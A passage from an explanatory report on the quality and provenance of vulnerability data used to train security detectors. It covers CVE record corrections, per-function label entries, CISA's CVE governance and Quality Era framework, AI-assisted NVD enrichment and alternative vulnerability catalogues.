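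- **SLSA** (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades how far users can trust the account of how a program was built. At the lowest level the account merely exists. At the next, a hosted build service signs it, and at the third, the people whose code the service builds can't forge it. A dataset builder could run a labelling script on such a service, but hand labelling would need signed statements from the reviewers instead.
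- **Model signing**, released by the Open Source Security Foundation in April 2025, makes a list of a model's files with their hashes and signs the list. The same method works for a folder of dataset files. A signed detector can still contain a backdoor if somebody planted it before the signing.
- **SPDX 3.0 and CycloneDX** are formats for listing the components of software. SPDX 3.0 has a section for datasets, with fields for how people collected and processed the data and for known bias and noise. CycloneDX can describe a dataset and name the people responsible for it. These descriptions usually cover a dataset as a whole, so tracing one function's label takes additional records.

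In May 2025 the US National Security Agency, CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the UK published non-binding joint guidance called *AI Data Security*. They recommended that organisations track where training data came from, use hashes to check that it hasn't been altered, and sign trusted changes.

It is unclear how many security datasets follow any of these standards. Papers that use CIC-IDS2017 often don't identify the version, which suggests that even a basic inventory is far from routine.

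### An entry for one labelled function

To withdraw labels after a correction, a dataset needs an entry for each function. For one of the two functions in the curl fix, it could look like this:

| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Code | `replace_existing` in lib/cookie.c, as it was before the repair, with a hash |
| Label | Vulnerable |
| Labelling rule | The fixing commit changed this function |
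| Source | CVE-2025-9086 and the Git number of the fixing commit |
| Details copied from the source | Weakness type CWE-125, from curl |
| Copy of the record used | Download date and hash |
| Independent evidence | None so far; could be a working attack or a named reviewer |
| Status | Active, under review or withdrawn |

A program could check the CVE list every day and mark a label "under review" whenever its source record changed. It should do this even if the record has not been rejected. When curl moved the start of the affected range from 7.31.0 to 8.13.0, the record stayed valid, but any labels based on the older versions became wrong.

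The program would also need the reason for a rejection. MITRE rejected the SQLite records because the claims were false, but a number may also be rejected because it duplicates another or was never used. According to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2026) for 19 August, unused numbers end up rejected when a CNA loses its status. If the record was a duplicate, the function is still vulnerable, and only its CVE number has to be changed to the surviving one.

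When a reported vulnerability turns out to be false, the code's label should change to "unknown" rather than "safe", because disproving one flaw doesn't rule out others. Functions labelled "safe" only because the supposed fix didn't change them should also become "unknown". They need their own entries, or nobody will find them. A label can stay if it also has independent evidence, such as a working attack.

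None of this repairs a detector already trained on the withdrawn labels. Its owner has to decide whether to retrain it, and the number of withdrawn labels in each class is a better guide for that decision than the total.

### A contract renewed at the last minute

Every such entry depends on the CVE list, whose future was briefly in doubt in April 2025. MITRE runs the list under a contract with CISA, and CISA extended that contract one day before it was due to expire, according to SC Media's *CISA publishes framework for improving CVE program as vulnerability counts rise* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Launches Roadmap for the CVE Program* put the reported extension at 11 months. Members of the CVE Board, which helps run the programme, had meanwhile announced a non-profit that could take over the list, according to Security Boulevard's *CISA Lays Out Roadmap for CVE Program’s ‘Quality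 Era’* (2025).

CISA responded in September 2025 with a strategy that described the previous decade as a "Growth Era", in which the programme had recruited more than 460 CNAs. CISA (2025) wanted the next decade to focus on trust, responsiveness and data quality. The agency opposed private control of the list, arguing that a company would face conflicts of interest and might put its shareholders ahead of national security. It did allow for "diversified funding" under government sponsorship.

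Supporters of a non-profit can point to CISA's troubles. SC Media reports that the agency lost more than a thousand staff and nearly $500 million in funding in 2025, though its acting director says it remains fully able to do its work. A commentator at Energy Central thought the programme was stable but slow to change because CISA left daily decisions to MITRE and the Board.

### The "Quality Era" framework

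On 22 September 2026 CISA published a second paper, *CVE Program: Establishing a Quality Era Framework*, which divides quality into four dimensions. SC Media lists the measures CISA proposes for each.

| Dimension | Examples of proposed measures |
|---|---|
| Programme governance | Speed of decisions; conflicts of interest found and resolved; trust in surveys |
| Ecosystem participation | Number and diversity of active CNAs; participation in working groups |
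| Data infrastructure | System uptime; frequency of validation errors |
| CVE record content | Share of records that meet set quality criteria; rate of corrections after publication |

Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program*, points out that CISA presents these only as potential measures and sets no targets or deadlines. In IT Pro's *How CISA plans to shake up the CVE program*, Ronald Lewis of the security company Black Duck welcomed the paper but asked what error rate would be acceptable and how quickly CNAs should respond. The "shake-up" in O'Flaherty's November article, *CISA’s CVE program shake-up* (2026), is this same framework, not a further change.

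The last dimension matters most for detectors, but its second measure, the rate of corrections, is hard to interpret. A low rate could mean that records are accurate or that nobody corrects them. The NVD had never updated its entries for two thirds of the inconsistent records that Dong and colleagues sampled, so those entries would score well on this measure despite the inconsistencies. A high rate could come from careless CNAs or from conscientious ones like curl. Checking a random sample of records against the code would distinguish these cases, but it would take much more work.

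The CVE Program's consumer working group, which represents people who use the records, is drafting more precise measures in its *CVE Data Quality Assessment Framework*. For each task people perform with the data, the framework specifies how the information can fail and defines a metric that a computer can calculate for each failure. The group's *Development Process and Validation Gates*, which sets out the theory behind the framework, calls a record "meaningful" if it describes something that could be the case and "correct" if it describes what is the case.

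The SQLite record CVE-2026-51302 names a function that does not exist in version 3.41, so its claim could not have been true as written, and a program could detect that. Finding the error in another SQLite record, CVE-2026-51300, required someone to read the code.

### Several flaws in one record

The Board has moved faster in responding to some CNAs' new practice of putting several vulnerabilities into one CVE record. One CNA defended the practice by citing rising volumes and efficiency, according to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2026) for 5 August. Board members worried that it would disrupt tools that rely on identifying each vulnerability separately.

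Bundling flaws in one record can hide a detector's blind spot. Suppose half the functions labeled SQL injection in a test set really have missing permission checks, because their records covered both flaws and the dataset's builder copied only one weakness type. A detector that finds 80% of the SQL injection flaws and none of the missing permission checks will have a measured recall of 40% for SQL injection. It will look mediocre at finding SQL injection, which it does well, and its inability to find missing permission checks will go unnoticed.

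At its 2 September meeting, the CVE Board planned to require, rather than recommend, that each CVE number cover only one vulnerability, by replacing "SHOULD" with "MUST" in the rules for CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs). The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2026) for that day also call for a formal procedure against CNAs that break the rules, starting with a notice and retraining and ending with possible removal.

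This concerns how many flaws a record describes rather than whether those flaws exist. The agendas and action items for the Board's meetings on 5 August, 19 August and 2 September do not mention the SQLite records, though the Board sent a new version of the CNA rules to a vote at the first meeting.

### Proof before publication, or speed

The SQLite episode is the obvious argument for requiring proof. The rule would matter most for MITRE and others who publish records about other people's software, since vendors can usually check claims about their own products easily.

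But checking every claim thoroughly is impractical. Dong and colleagues spent a person-year testing versions for seven cases. At that rate, the 96,000 records that the website CVEForecast.org forecasts for 2026 would take about 13,700 person-years. The researchers tested many versions of each program, so a simpler check would be faster, but even an hour per record would occupy more than 50 people full time.

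Delay also hurts defenders, because attackers may already be using a flaw that administrators can't look up or scan for until it has a record. If the rules required the maker's confirmation, an unresponsive or embarrassed company could keep a real flaw off the list.

The kind of proof required could create a new gap in training data. If MITRE accepted only reports with an input that crashes the program, its catalogue would be biased towards memory errors, as crash-based benchmarks are, and so would every dataset built from it.

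A lighter check would avoid most of these problems. Without running any code, a program could confirm that the functions, lines and file changes in a report exist in the versions it names. That would have stopped four of the six SQLite records Berger examined. When a report fails the check, record keepers should ask the reporter about it rather than reject it automatically, because people sometimes report real flaws against the wrong version. The check would make careless forgery less effective, though a skilled forger could still get past it.

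Another option is to publish records immediately and state what anyone has verified. Outside bodies can already add information to CVE records, as CISA does, and CISA wants to authorise more bodies to do so. With a field for failed reproductions, the Fedora maintainer's finding of 28 July could have been recorded before other organisations rated the records. Dataset builders could then leave out unverified claims while administrators still received early warnings.

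The pressure for speed will probably grow. The Board is preparing a limited pilot for "frontier AI researchers", organisations that might report flaws on a large scale. The pilot adds expectations for participants but does not change the existing rules. On 19 August, after questions about the pilot, the Board asked a small group to examine how to handle duplicate findings and credit.

### AI in the NVD

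NIST faces the same growth in volume. If 96,000 new records arrive in 2026, as forecast, and NIST enriches about as many as it did in 2025, some 54,000 would go unenriched. In August it asked the public how AI could help, and accepted comments until 13 October. Edwards (2026), in *NIST Seeks Input on National Vulnerability Database Modernization*, reports that the questions covered seven areas, including where automation could relieve bottlenecks and which tasks should still require human review. MeriTalk's *NIST Wants to Modernize National Vulnerability Database for AI Age* adds that NIST asked how to keep AI-based risk ranking transparent and auditable.

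NIST is already developing an AI tool called V-etalon to help with enrichment and plans to release it on GitHub, according to its *Shaping the NVD for the Future*. NIST's *ITL AI Webinar* (2026) announces a 17 September webinar on an enrichment process that uses AI agents and on early results from the NVD.

The case for automation is strong, since a record with a probable weakness type is more useful than one with none. But an enrichment model's overall accuracy can hide a blind spot. Suppose that 40 of every 1,000 records concern missing authorization, and the model labels 24 of those as improper input validation. If it gets everything else right, its accuracy is 97.6%, yet it mislabels 60% of the missing authorization records. This error is plausible, because the agents that Sun and Meng tested often named input validation as the cause, whatever the real flaw was. NIST would need to report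 accuracy for each weakness type to reveal this.

A detector built on a similar language model might then make the same mistake as the enrichment tool, so the two would agree and the error would be harder to notice. It would help to record whether a person or a model filled in each field, and which version of the model was used. NIST could then find and redo every entry from a faulty version, and dataset builders could exclude types assigned by a model from their test sets. The CVE Board's August minutes include a simple record of this kind, a note that Microsoft's Copilot wrote the first draft and people reviewed it.

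### One catalogue or several

The funding scare also strengthened the case for alternatives, because critics had long described the CVE Program as a single point of failure. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, opened the European Vulnerability Database in May 2025. It gives entries its own numbers and links them to CVE numbers where they exist. GCVE, a system started by Luxembourg's incident response centre CIRCL, lets approved organisations assign numbers without a central body handing them out. Its format can also represent existing CVE numbers.

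Having several vulnerability catalogues provides a backup if one loses its funding, and gives researchers somewhere else to report a vulnerability if a CVE Numbering Authority refuses their report. It may also improve accuracy, but only to the extent that the catalogues check claims independently instead of copying the CVE list.

A central list is useful mainly because everyone can refer to a flaw by the same number and a correction has an obvious place to start. Yet OSV still presented CVE-2026-51302 as real after MITRE had rejected it. With several independent catalogues, the maintainers of each would have to learn of the mistake and decide whether to withdraw their own entry.

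Separate numbers also create a risk for training data. If two catalogues list the same flaw and neither links to the other, a dataset builder who merges them may include it twice. If the builder then splits the records at random, with 80% for training and 20% for testing, 32% of these pairs will have one copy in each set. A detector can score well on those test copies just by memorizing the training copies. Links between catalogues would prevent most of this duplication, and hashes of the affected functions would catch many of the remaining copies, even if their catalogue numbers differ.
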